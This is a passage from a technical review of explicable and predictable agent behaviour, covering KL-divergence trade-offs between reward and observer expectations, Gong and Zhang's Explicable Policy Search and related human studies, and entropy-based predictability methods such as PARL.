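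Divergence can handle continuous actions more easily than distances between symbolic plans can. Suppose a person expects a car to brake with about 30% of its full force, with a bell-curve spread of five percentage points, and the car's braking has the same spread around 31%. The divergence is $(31-30)^2 / (2 \times 5^2) = 0.02$ nats. If the car's braking were centred on 60% instead, the divergence would be 18 nats. But a car that always brakes with exactly 31% has infinite divergence, because the person's bell curve gives no probability to any single exact value, so the agent's own behaviour needs some spread too.

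### Choosing between two routes

The trade-off has an exact solution when the agent makes one choice and each option has a fixed return. Let option $i$ have return $R_i$, let $q_i$ be the probability the observer gives it, and let $p_i$ be the probability that the agent takes it. The agent maximises

$$\sum_i p_i R_i - \lambda \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

To find the best $p$, define

$$p_i^* = \frac{q_i\, e^{R_i/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j q_j\, e^{R_j/\lambda}.$$

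Taking logarithms gives $R_i = \lambda \log (p_i^*/q_i) + \lambda \log Z$. Put this into the objective and the $q_i$ cancel, which leaves

$$\lambda \log Z - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p^*).$$

Since $Z$ does not depend on $p$, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, $p^*$ is the unique best choice. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives essentially this proof. In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) traces the formula to control theory work in the 2000s and remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

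The solution takes the observer's expectation and tilts it towards options with higher returns. Imagine a delivery robot with a short route that returns 10 and a familiar one that returns 8. The observer expects the short route with probability 0.1 and the familiar one with probability 0.9. If $p$ is the probability that the robot takes the short route, then

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.1}{0.9}\, e^{(10-8)/\lambda}.$$

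| $\lambda$ | Probability of short route | Expected return | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 9.72 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 8.90 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 8.46 | 0.07 |
| Limit as $\lambda$ grows | 0.10 | 8.20 | 0 |

The first reductions in surprise lose the least return per nat. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.5 removes 0.72 nats of surprise and loses 0.28 of return, whereas raising it from 1 to 2 removes only 0.33 nats and loses 0.44. At each value of $\lambda$, the last small reduction in surprise lowers the robot's return by $\lambda$ per nat.

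At any positive $\lambda$, the robot picks its route at random, with weighted odds. At $\lambda = 1$, always taking the familiar route would score $8 - 0.11 = 7.89$ and always taking the short one $10 - 2.30 = 7.70$, but the weighted random choice scores 8.49. Even when $\lambda$ is very large, the robot still takes the short route one time in ten, because it copies her uncertainty as well as her preference for the familiar route.

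### Why the agent cannot choose the wind

The same formula applies to whole trajectories, as $p^*(\tau) \propto p_H(\tau)\, e^{R(\tau)/\lambda}$, if the dynamics are deterministic and both parties know them. Otherwise, it changes the probabilities of chance outcomes, which the agent can't control, as well as the probabilities of the agent's actions.

Go back to the gap between the buildings. Say the drone's return is 12 if it gets through and 0 if a gust hits it, which happens half the time, so that the gap is worth 6 on average. A sheltered route always returns 8. This time the observer knows about the wind, and she thinks the drone equally likely to go either way. At $\lambda = 1$, the trajectory formula gives these weights:

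- through the gap without a gust: $0.25\, e^{12} \approx 40{,}689$
- through the gap with a gust: $0.25\, e^{0} = 0.25$
- the sheltered route: $0.5\, e^{8} \approx 1{,}490$

The drone would therefore use the gap 96% of the time and almost never meet a gust. No policy can produce that distribution, because the drone can choose its route but cannot control the wind. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains that an agent planning this way in effect assumes it has some control over the dynamics. It takes large risks for a good outcome it cannot bring about. If only the policy may vary, the gap is worth its average of 6, and the drone should use it with probability $e^6/(e^6 + e^8) \approx 0.12$.

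For tasks with many steps, the agent can work backwards from the end with a soft Bellman recursion. (An ordinary Bellman recursion finds the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it.) With the dynamics term included, the equations are

$$Q(s,a) = r_A(s,a) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T_A(\cdot \mid s,a) \,\|\, T_H(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T_A}[V(s')],$$

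$$V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_a \pi_H(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda},$$

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_H(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\lambda}.$$

The recursion takes an ordinary average over the next state, which the agent cannot choose, and reweights only the action probabilities. $V$ is a soft maximum that approaches the value of the best action as $\lambda$ shrinks, and the average value of the actions she expects as $\lambda$ grows.

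Levine derives the recursion for a reference policy that treats all actions alike. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Matching*, state it for any reference policy, which an agent needs when the reference is what an observer expects. They study how to train language models to reason, and their equations have no dynamics term. Adding one is simple because it depends only on the current state and action, so it can be subtracted from the reward. If the observer again thinks gusts hit the gap one time in twenty, the gap's value at $\lambda = 1$ falls from 6 to 5.17, and the drone uses the gap 6% of the time instead of 12%.

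Do and colleagues also prove that a policy $\pi$ falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ by $\lambda/(1-\gamma)$ times the average divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \| \pi^*)$ over the states $\pi$ visits, with earlier states counting for more. This is the many-step version of the term $-\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \| p^*)$ in the single-choice case.

### Does the agent need to match her expectation both ways?

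Gong and Zhang think a trajectory should occur exactly as often as the observer expects, so the score should fall whether the agent follows it more or less often than that. They reject a simpler score, the probability the observer gives to the agent's trajectory averaged over its runs, because it never penalises an agent for repeating the trajectory she considers most likely.

The logarithm of the likelihood shows what a one-sided score rewards:

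$$\mathbb{E}_{p_A}[\log p_H(\tau)] = -H(p_A) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_A \,\|\, p_H).$$

The score rises when the agent's behaviour gets closer to what she expects, but also when the agent simply becomes more deterministic. A delivery robot that adds $\lambda$ times this score to its return always takes the short route when $\lambda$ is below 0.91 and always takes the familiar route when $\lambda$ is above 0.91. When $\lambda$ is 0.91, a robot that uses the KL divergence instead takes each route half the time.

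Cao and colleagues found that language models can appear more human-like mostly because their choices become more deterministic. They turned 25 psychological tasks into text games for language models and trained a neural network on people's choices in each task to predict what a person would do next. Each language model's score was the average log-probability that the network gave to its choices. Scores rose when the models could see a record of their earlier moves. For two of the models, the researchers could recover the probabilities behind each choice and split the gain into a change in entropy and a change in divergence from the network's predictions. Lower entropy accounted for 76% to 95% of the gain in three of the four memory set-ups. When the models instead saw the six past moves most relevant to the present one, their scores rose even though their divergence increased.

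In one of the tasks, the player sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter a given number of places earlier. A player who always answers "no match" is no better than chance at telling matches from non-matches, but averages a log-likelihood of −0.25 nats per answer, while real people average −0.46. Likelihood therefore rates this player as more humanlike than real people. Its KL divergence is 0.25 nats, compared with about zero for people and 0.04 for one of the language models with a full memory. Cao and colleagues used approximate probabilities, and none of the changes in divergence that came with memory was statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Neither problem affects the result for the "no match" player, because its probabilities are known exactly.

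Gong and Zhang are right to want a two-sided match if the aim is to resemble a person's behaviour, but this is less clear if the aim is to avoid surprising her. The surprise of an event is usually defined as $-\log$ of the probability she gave it, and the KL divergence is her average surprise *minus the entropy of the agent's own behaviour*. An agent can therefore have a low divergence and still surprise her often. In the letter task, a player who answers at random has a divergence of 0.26 nats, almost the same as the player who always answers "no match". But under the model of human choices, the random answers have an average surprise of 0.95 nats, nearly four times the 0.25 nats for always answering "no match".

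The delivery robot has the same problem. If it chooses routes with exactly the probabilities she expects, its divergence is zero and her average surprise is 0.33 nats per trip. If it always takes the familiar route, its divergence and her average surprise are both 0.11 nats. Always taking the familiar route therefore surprises someone watching a single trip less on average, even though its divergence is higher.

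The case for a two-sided match depends on what her 10% means and how long she watches. If she believes the robot varies its route, she would give 50 familiar trips in a row a probability of about 0.005, so they would surprise her. If she thinks the robot has a fixed habit but is unsure which, she would learn the habit from the same 50 trips. Participants in Gong and Zhang's driving study rated individual recorded runs, so their ratings cannot show whether people care how often each trajectory occurs.

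The simulations in the same paper do not settle the question either. Gong and Zhang report explicability scores for four kinds of agent in four navigation tasks. Most of the scores are well above zero, but the negative of a KL divergence can never be positive. Every score is also within five points of the same agent's average return. This suggests that the scores may include the return, in which case an agent could score highly largely by being good at the task.

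### Other ways to score surprise

The delivery robot also shows how some of the alternatives differ. The table scores four policies, using the observer's expectation of 0.1 for the short route:

| Probability of short route | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_A \| p_H)$ | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_H \| p_A)$ | Average surprise | Probability of her most expected trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | infinite | 2.30 | 0 |
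| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 1.20 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0.11 | infinite | 0.11 | 1 |

**The KL divergence in the opposite order**, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_H \| p_A)$, averages over what she expects and penalises the agent for leaving any of it out. Papers on reinforcement learning, such as *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), call this order "forward" and Gong and Zhang's order "reverse". The best probabilities become $p_i = \lambda q_i / (c - R_i)$, with $c$ chosen so that they add up to one. The robot takes the short route with probability 0.78, 0.59 and 0.32 at $\lambda = 0.5$, 1 and 2, which is close to the results for Gong and Zhang's order.

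The difference appears at small weights. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the robot still takes the familiar route about once in 22 trips with the opposite order, but only about once in 54 million with Gong and Zhang's. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a language model trained with the opposite order never stops giving either correct or incorrect answers if its reference gives both. This helps preserve old abilities, but the same order suits the drone badly. The drone's observer expects a straight flight that the wind makes impossible, so the divergence is infinite for every policy the drone could follow. Gong and Zhang's order avoids this. It also averages over the agent's own trajectories, which the agent can generate by running its policy, whereas the opposite order needs samples of the trajectories the observer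 expects.

A designer could instead measure how often the agent produces the trajectory she thinks is most likely. This is sensible with two routes but becomes too strict as tasks get longer. An agent that takes her expected action 90% of the time follows her whole expected trajectory in only 12% of 20-step runs, even in a deterministic environment. And since the drone can never fly straight, all its policies score zero, so it has no reason to prefer one available route over another.

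**Return in the observer's model.** *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* tested for surprise by comparing the costs of two plans in the observer's model. For a noisily rational observer of a deterministic task, the log-probability of a trajectory is $\beta$ times its return in her model, minus a constant. Return and log-probability therefore rank trajectories in the same order, but only log-probability measures how surprising a trajectory is to her. If she expects the familiar route over the short one at nine to one, its return in her model could be 2.2 higher, if $\beta = 1$, or only 0.44 higher, if $\beta = 5$. Evaluating a policy inside her model also ignores the real dynamics. If she assumes still air, a drone that steered straight ahead would score perfectly in her model even while the real wind carried it away.

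The KL divergence accounts for similarity between trajectories only through the probabilities the observer gives them. If she thinks two paths are equally unlikely, they are equally surprising, even if one stays close to the path she expected and the other goes in the opposite direction. In Gong and Zhang's example, they judged the drone's zigzag more expected than the smooth curve because it stays closer to a straight line. Their measure gives the same ranking only if her model assigns the zigzag a higher probability, which it might not if she expects the drone to avoid sharp turns. They describe similarity between trajectories and similarity between distributions as separate, important aspects of explicability, and leave combining them to future work.

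The two kinds of measure seem to agree about behaviour that is nearly the same. Fujikawa and colleagues compared 100 language models as agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They found each model's five nearest neighbours, using a distance based on the log-probabilities that the models gave to the same recorded actions. They then ran the models and counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one model's sequence of actions into another's. The neighbours' sequences were closer to the model's own than other models' sequences were, by 0.88 standard deviations, compared with 0.40 for the five models closest in size. The similarity had disappeared by about the 30th neighbour. An agent that badly surprises people behaves very differently from what they expect, so the choice of measure matters most when surprise is large, which is also when a measure is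 most needed.

### What it costs to estimate

When the observer's model is known, a program can estimate an agent's divergence from it by running the agent's policy many times and averaging $\log (p_A/p_H)$. At $\lambda = 1$, the delivery robot's log-ratio is 1.51 on a short trip and −0.49 on a familiar one, and it takes about 100 trips to estimate the average of 0.41 with a standard error of 0.1. A program that can read both policies' probabilities needs fewer trips, because it can calculate the divergence exactly in each state and needs the runs only to find which states occur. But whenever the policy changes, the states it visits change too, so the program needs new runs.

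Comparing many agents with one another takes much more computation. Each agent has to produce its own trajectories and score those of every other agent, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of agents. Fujikawa and colleagues did this for eight language models on 988 ALFWorld tasks. The models produced 7,904 trajectories with 187,961 steps, and each model scored all of them.

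To avoid running each new model, the researchers had every model score one fixed set of trajectories and estimated the divergences from the differences between the scores. The estimates put the 28 pairs of models in almost the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but were too high by a median factor of 7.5. Using 3,200 trajectories instead of 100 made the estimates steadier but no closer to the true values. The method's mathematical guarantee covers only pairs of agents that behave almost identically.

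This is good enough for identifying similar agents, but not for setting a trade-off. An agent that overestimated its divergence 7.5-fold would act as though $\lambda$ were 7.5 times as large. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the delivery robot would take the short route on 16% of its trips instead of 86%. A designer could correct for a constant error by lowering $\lambda$, but 7.5 is the middle value across pairs of models, and the error for a particular agent and observer could be quite different.

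Even the compute-intensive method requires access to the probability of every action. Fujikawa and colleagues could use only models with downloadable weights, and Cao and colleagues had to leave GPT-5.6 Luna out of their divergence analysis because its interface did not return probabilities. People do not provide them either, so an agent has to infer what its observer expects from the judgements she can give.

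## Can an agent learn what people expect of it?

Few people could state the probability they give to a trajectory, but most could watch two clips and say which is closer to what they expected. Gong and Zhang base Explicable Policy Search (EPS) on these comparisons. The agent uses a person's answers to learn a *surrogate reward*, which gives each state and action a number that is high where the agent's behaviour fits the person's expectations. It then looks for a policy that does well on the task reward and the surrogate reward together.

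### From comparisons to a policy

The method repeats a cycle of five steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy and stores what happened.
2. A neural network learns the dynamics from these runs, as a mean and a spread for the next state.
3. The program picks pairs of short segments from the runs, favouring pairs whose answer it is least sure of, and a person says which segment in each pair is more expected.
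4. A second network fits the surrogate reward $u_H(s,a)$ to the answers.
5. Soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, improves the policy using the combined reward.

Step 4 needs a model of how she answers. Gong and Zhang use a softmax over the two segments $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$:

$$P(\sigma_1 \text{ more expected}) = \frac{\exp \sum_{\sigma_1} u_H(s,a)}{\exp \sum_{\sigma_1} u_H(s,a) + \exp \sum_{\sigma_2} u_H(s,a)}.$$

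The network adjusts $u_H$ until her actual answers are as probable as possible. Ideally, $u_H$ would then equal $\log \pi_H + \log T_H$, the log-probability she gives to each action and its result. The policy search maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_A} \sum_t \gamma^t \Big[ r_A + \lambda \big( u_H + H_{T_A} + H_\pi \big) \Big],$$

where $H_{T_A}$ is the entropy of the next state and $H_\pi$ the entropy of the policy. With the ideal surrogate and no discounting, the terms multiplied by $\lambda$ add up to the negative KL divergence between the agent's trajectories and those she expects. Soft actor-critic already rewards random action choice, so it handles $H_\pi$ without modification. EPS uses the learned dynamics to estimate $H_{T_A}$.

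The delivery robot's observer expects the familiar route with probability 0.9, so she has every reason to call it more expected than the short one every time she is asked. The softmax, however, predicts that she will do so in only nine comparisons out of ten. If she always gives the same answer, the best-fitting gap between the two routes grows without limit, and the agent wrongly concludes that she thinks the short route almost impossible. The agent can recover her 10% from her answers only if she picks the short route in about one comparison in ten.

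### Expected or preferred?

The technique comes from work on learning rewards from human preferences, in which people say which of two segments of behaviour they prefer. The wording of the question matters because people's expectations can differ from their preferences. For example, a commuter may expect the bus to be late but prefer it to be on time.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows that preferences also depend on beliefs, using the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. One clip shows the robot moving left, towards the edge and away from the treasure. A person who thinks the left edge is a dead end will prefer a different clip. Someone who thinks the grid wraps around will prefer this one, because she expects the robot to reappear on the right, close to the treasure. Although both people want the same thing, a program that assumes they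 know the true layout may wrongly conclude that the second person values the left edge itself.

Marklund and Van Roy want to recover the person's goal without her mistaken belief. They score each segment by the reward within it plus her own estimate of what will follow, $\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$, and prove that under two axioms the resulting reward ranks possible futures as she does, even if her estimates are wrong. EPS needs the mistaken belief, because it makes her expect one route over another. Its score also doesn't need $V$, because the probability of a segment, given its first state, is the product of the probabilities of its steps, whatever happens afterwards. The plain sum in the softmax is therefore right for expectations, though it would be a poor model of preferences.

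It is unclear whether participants in Gong and Zhang's driving study chose the behaviour they expected or the behaviour they preferred. In the main paper, Gong and Zhang say they asked which segment was more expected, but in the supplement they write that participants selected their "preferred behavior" from each pair. An earlier abstract on the method, *Explicable Policy Search via Preference-Based Learning under Human Biases*, also describes the aim as trading off optimality with human preferences. A participant who expected a car to skid but preferred that it didn't could have answered either way.

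### Does the surrogate hold everything the agent needs?

Gong and Zhang argue that the surrogate holds exactly the information about the observer that the policy search requires. The objective uses only the sum $\log \pi_H + \log T_H$, so the agent does not have to learn her policy and her dynamics separately, which they consider possible but impractical. But if she finds braking on ice surprising, the surrogate does not show whether she thinks brakes fail on ice or expects the car to steer instead. A designer would need to know which to correct her belief.

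In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, a user with a wrong idea of the physics demonstrated a task. Their program first learned the physics the user believed in, then used it to interpret the demonstrations. It recovered the user's reward accurately, while the standard method, which assumed the user knew the true physics, did not.

A more technical problem is that $u_H(s,a)$ depends only on the state and action, whereas $\log T_H(s' \mid s,a)$ also depends on the next state. In the earlier drone example, gusts hit the drone half the time as it flies through a gap, but the observer thinks they do so one time in twenty. In her model, a clean passage has log-probability $\log 0.95 \approx -0.05$ and a gust $\log 0.05 \approx -3.00$. The surrogate $u_H$ has to assign both outcomes the same value. The policy search would still work if that value were the average under the true gust probability,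 −1.52, because the drone cannot control whether a gust hits.

But fitting the comparisons may not produce the average. Suppose she compares clips of the gap with clips of a sheltered route that she thinks is equally likely and that never holds a surprise. Under the softmax, she will call the gap more expected 49% of the time if there is no gust and 5% of the time if there is one, or 27% overall. The single number that reproduces 27% is −1.01. After adding the entropy of the wind, 0.69, the agent calculates a penalty of 0.31 nats for using the gap, when the true divergence is 0.83. In longer clips, the surrogate can assign some of the surprise to the place where the gust blows the drone, but then the drone is penalised for being there even if she expected it to go there. Making the surrogate depend on the next state as well would solve the problem.

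Gong and Zhang also claim that the surrogate is unique. Adding a constant to it at every step changes no comparison between segments of equal length, so their proof relies on trajectories of different lengths. In a world with a finite number of states, every extra step multiplies in another probability, so the formula implies that a longer trajectory is almost always less expected. People are unlikely to judge trajectories that way. The constant matters in any task that ends when the agent reaches its goal. Gong and Zhang's navigation tasks subtract one point per step, and at $\lambda = 2$ a surrogate that is 0.5 too high everywhere would cancel this penalty and remove the agent's incentive to reach the goal.

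Similar ambiguities arise in recovering a reward from the behaviour of a noisily rational agent. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that even unlimited trajectories leave several features of the reward undetermined. For example, the reward for an action can be divided among the possible next states in different ways without changing the agent's behaviour, as long as the average stays the same. This is harmless when there is only one set of dynamics, but EPS has two, the agent's and the observer's. A division that leaves the average unchanged under the observer's dynamics can change it under the agent's.

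Gong and Zhang concede that finding the unique surrogate would require fitting all possible pairs of trajectories, which is not feasible. Instead, they clip the learned values to a fixed range and normalise them. Clipping keeps a perfectly consistent observer from producing an unlimited penalty. Normalising changes what the surrogate means. If it halves the gap between the delivery robot's two routes, from 2.2 to 1.1, the agent plans for an observer who expects the familiar route at odds of three to one instead of nine to one. Because the entropy terms are still in nats, their sum with the normalised surrogate is no longer a KL divergence, and a designer has to find a suitable $\lambda$ by experiment. Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025) confirm in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, a later version with constraints, that the weights need careful trial and error.

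One strength of the surrogate is that it does not assume the observer thinks like a planner. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang et al., 2025) argues that people often expect others to follow simple scripts, such as waiting for a green light and then crossing. A surrogate can represent a script that depends only on the current state, but not one that requires memory. For example, a robot patrolling a corridor passes the same spot in both directions. If the state is only the robot's position, $u_H$ can't represent the observer's expectation that it will keep going in the same direction.

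### Demonstrations and corrections

Besides comparisons, demonstrations and interruptions can provide evidence of what people expect. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, propose fitting a distribution to motions that people demonstrate or endorse for a known goal, then adjusting it based on when people interrupt the robot. A trajectory's adjusted probability is proportional to its probability under the fitted distribution times the probability that nobody interrupts it. If 10% of demonstrations use the short route and the rest use a familiar one, and people interrupt half of the robot's short trips but none of its familiar ones, the short route's estimated probability falls from 10% to about 5%.

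Their predictability score is the average log-probability per step of the robot's motion under this distribution. Unlike EPS, it leaves out the robot's own entropy. Demonstrations and interventions are also ambiguous evidence of what people expect. A demonstration shows what a person would do, but she may expect a wheeled robot to act differently. She may also stop the robot because it is about to break something, even if she expected it to. Pagliarani and colleagues call both estimates proxies, to be checked against people's reported surprise and how accurately they anticipate the robot.

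### Four navigation tasks

Gong and Zhang first tested EPS with simulated observers in four small worlds. The agent moves across a 7 × 7 area with some random error. It gains reward for progress, loses one point per step, and receives 100 points at the goal or loses 100 in a pit.

In the first two worlds, D1 and D2, the observer wrongly believes that the agent's movements become less reliable near the pit. In D3 and D4, the agent can take an icy path or a sandy one. The observer thinks it slips on ice and copes well with sand. In fact it is good on ice, while on sand it easily gets stuck in D3 and is only slower in D4.

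The comparison included three other methods. Soft actor-critic (SAC) used only the task reward. Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences (DRLHP) learned a reward from the observer's answers and ignored the task reward. Policy shaping trained one policy on the task reward and another on the observer's answers, then multiplied their action probabilities. The table gives averages over 100 runs, with the reported explicability scores and the difference between each score and the return.

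| World | Measure | EPS | SAC | DRLHP | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Return | 95.53 | 97.46 | 74.51 | 93.91 |
| | Reported explicability | 94.87 | 92.57 | 73.01 | 89.17 |
| | Difference | −0.66 | −4.89 | −1.50 | −4.74 |
| D2 | Return | 94.07 | 95.65 | 23.28 | 95.55 |
| | Reported explicability | 92.10 | 91.00 | 20.94 | 90.66 |
| | Difference | −1.97 | −4.65 | −2.34 | −4.89 |
| D3 | Return | 96.80 | 94.47 | −50.76 | −178.76 |
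| | Reported explicability | 94.72 | 91.88 | −50.79 | −181.46 |
| | Difference | −2.08 | −2.59 | −0.03 | −2.70 |
| D4 | Return | 92.37 | 93.27 | 26.52 | 90.11 |
| | Reported explicability | 92.17 | 90.77 | 26.49 | 90.11 |
| | Difference | −0.20 | −2.50 | −0.03 | 0.00 |

The supplement gives no formula to explain why most of the scores are positive. But the differences support the earlier suspicion that each score includes the return, because they are never above zero and fit the routes that Gong and Zhang describe. In D3, EPS and SAC both took the icy path and have similar differences. In D4, EPS switched to the sandy path the observer expected, and its difference is far closer to zero than SAC's. The scores are probably the return plus a negative divergence, perhaps weighted.

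On that reading, EPS matched expectations better than SAC in all four worlds but was the best of the four methods only in D1 and D2, where it took a detour around the pit. Gong and Zhang report that EPS had the highest explicability in all four, but its lead in D3 and D4 comes from the return included in the score.

The reading also explains the agent's choices on sand. In D4, EPS earned 0.90 less return than SAC but came 2.30 closer to what the observer expected, which is worthwhile at any $\lambda$ above 0.4. In D3, DRLHP matched the observer's expectation almost perfectly but earned 147.56 less than EPS, which would be worthwhile only if $\lambda$ were about 72. Gong and Zhang used values between 2.0 and 2.8, so the agent took the sandy path in D4 and avoided it in D3. They tuned $\lambda$ by hand for each world to bring out such contrasts. When they varied it from 0 to 3, higher values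 moved the agent's paths closer to the ones the observer expected, as the formula predicts.

Policy shaping got stuck in D3 because it multiplied two policies that favoured different actions, each of which would work only if the agent followed it all the way. If one policy chooses between two actions with probabilities (0.1, 0.9) and the other with (0.9, 0.1), their normalised product is an even split. The exact solution to the KL problem is also a product, of $\pi_H$ and $e^{Q/\lambda}$, but its $Q$ accounts for what the combined policy will do later.

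DRLHP's low returns show how rough the learned surrogate was. DRLHP learned from the same kind of answers as EPS, and its return varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 30 to 56 points. Gong and Zhang attribute this to the difficulty of working out which steps deserve credit when rewards are rare. The surrogate was still useful when added to a reliable task reward. When the simulated observer had no false beliefs, EPS recovered SAC's behaviour and learned slightly faster, because her answers then favoured the same behaviour as the task reward.

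### A car on a sleety road

In the driving study, which used real people, a simulated car follows another on a highway and the car in front slows down abruptly. The task reward came from participants' ratings, from 1 to 5, of how much four things matter: distance to the car in front (4.57), staying in lane (3.78), average speed (3.42) and speed relative to nearby cars (3.28). Fifteen people took part in the training phase, and one failed an attention check. The other 14 compared pairs of clips, and their answers were used to train EPS and DRLHP. Most of the 14 expected the brakes to work well on sleet.

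The three cars behaved quite differently. The SAC car steered into the next lane at once, the best response by the task reward, since braking does little on sleet. The DRLHP car braked in its lane and came dangerously close to the one in front. The EPS car, with $\lambda = 2$, braked first and then changed lanes. Eleven new participants, told that the road was sleety, gave the cars these ratings:

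| Method | Mean rating (1–10) | Standard deviation | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPS | 7.6 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| DRLHP | 5.9 | 2.2 | 9.6 |
| SAC | 5.0 | 2.3 | 11.9 |

An analysis of variance found a significant difference among the three cars' ratings, $F(2,30) = 3.665$, $p = 0.037$. That test assumes the 33 ratings came from 33 different people, but the same 11 people rated every car. A test for repeated ratings could have given a stronger or weaker result, depending on how correlated each person's ratings were across cars. Gong and Zhang did not report which pairs of cars differed. EPS led SAC by 2.6 points and DRLHP by 1.7, each with a standard error of about 1.0 if the ratings are treated as independent. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that people liked the EPS car more than the one that swerved at once, but weak evidence that they liked it more than the one that only braked.

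It is harder to tell why the raters liked it. Gong and Zhang point out that the importance ratings should have favoured the SAC car, and conclude that the raters overestimated the brakes. But four weighted factors describe good driving only crudely, and a rater who understood the effects of sleet might still dislike a sudden swerve. The ratings also can't be just a measure of how expected the behaviour was, because the DRLHP car learned only from people's answers and did what most of them seemed to expect, yet scored lower than EPS. Raters probably also noticed that the DRLHP car nearly hit something.

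### Can people predict what the agent will do?

A rating does not show whether someone could have predicted the car, and recent studies that asked for predictions suggest that the two can come apart. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, showed 210 people clips of a four-legged robot and asked what it would do next, with six possible answers. Without any signal, about 14% of predictions were right. When the robot leaned, crouched or gestured with its arm beforehand, about 44% were right. Yet people's confidence *fell* slightly, from 4.7 to 4.2 out of 7, and their trust in the robot did not change significantly. An experimenter who had collected only ratings would have concluded that the body movements were useless. (Written announcements such as "TURNING LEFT" did best, at 88%.)

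In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied a trade-off weight, $\lambda$, directly. A person steers towards one of two neighbouring objects while the robot infers which one she wants and helps. The robot maximises progress plus $\lambda$ times a legibility score, which is high for movements that suit the inferred object and not the other. Twenty people played a simulated version, which paused halfway so that they could say which object the robot had inferred.

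| $\lambda$ | Named the right object | Intuitiveness (1–10) | Collaboration (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 3.90 | 4.25 |
| 5 | 96% | 6.70 | 7.00 |
| 10 | 99% | 8.35 | 6.95 |

At $\lambda = 0$, people did little better than guessing. Raising the weight from 5 to 10 made the robot seem more intuitive but no better to work with, and some participants found it too assertive. In a second study, 15 people used a real robot arm. The legible version took 12% longer to reach the object, and people pushed the joystick 27% less. This is good evidence that giving up some efficiency can help people understand and work with a robot, though it concerns legibility rather than explicability.

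Other experiments also test whether people can predict an agent's actions, but for a different purpose. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), people learned how two robots behave and then predicted their actions in new grid worlds. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which participants predict an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. Both disguise the setting, for example by replacing mud with yellow squares, so that people cannot rely on what they already believe. This helps measure the effect of teaching or explanation, but an explicable agent is supposed to fit those existing beliefs.

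Computer predictors are a cheaper substitute for human participants. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) judges policies partly by how well a trained model forecasts their actions several steps ahead. Jha and colleagues compare their predictor with people. The predictor uses a language model to write short programs that could explain an agent's past moves, weights them by how well they fit, and runs the best ones to predict what the agent will do next. In a grid world, it predicted human players' moves as accurately as other people did. But a predictor can match people's accuracy while making different mistakes, and an observer's mistakes affect which actions surprise her.

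None of these studies tested an agent that trades reward for matching an observer's expectations. Hanni and colleagues ran their version on a physical robot arm, but they assumed a surrogate reward instead of learning one from people. A direct test could reuse the three cars. The experimenter would stop each clip just before the car reacts, ask participants what it will do, and ask again once it has begun to brake or steer. Most people in the training phase expected braking to be enough, so participants would probably predict the EPS car's first move but not its lane change.

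## Can behaviour be made predictable without a model of the observer?

The methods described so far all require information about what the observer expects. A second family requires none and defines predictable behaviour as behaviour whose trajectories have low entropy. The main example is Predictability-Aware Reinforcement Learning (PARL), which Jarne Ornia and colleagues first posted in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025.

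### Entropy as a cost paid at every step

PARL searches for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] - k\,\bar h(\pi), \qquad \bar h(\pi) = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T} H(s_0, \dots, s_T).$$

The first term is the ordinary expected return, $\bar h$ is the entropy rate, and $k$ is the trade-off weight. Because an MDP is Markov, the states before the present one don't help anyone predict the next. The entropy rate is therefore the long-run average of a *local entropy*, which measures how uncertain the next state is from each state the agent visits:

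$$l_\pi(s) = -\sum_{s'} P_\pi(s' \mid s) \log P_\pi(s' \mid s), \qquad P_\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s,a).$$

This turns a property of infinitely long trajectories into a cost per step, and reinforcement learning already has methods for reducing its average.

The two terms of the objective are on different scales, because the return is a discounted sum and the entropy rate is an average. With $\gamma = 0.99$, earning an extra 0.01 at every step adds 1 to the return, whereas removing 0.01 nats of entropy at every step adds only $0.01k$ to the objective. A value of $k$ that suits one discount factor may therefore be far too small or too large for another. Jarne Ornia and colleagues point out that the objective is simpler if the reward is also averaged per step.

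### A substitute that ignores the agent's own randomness

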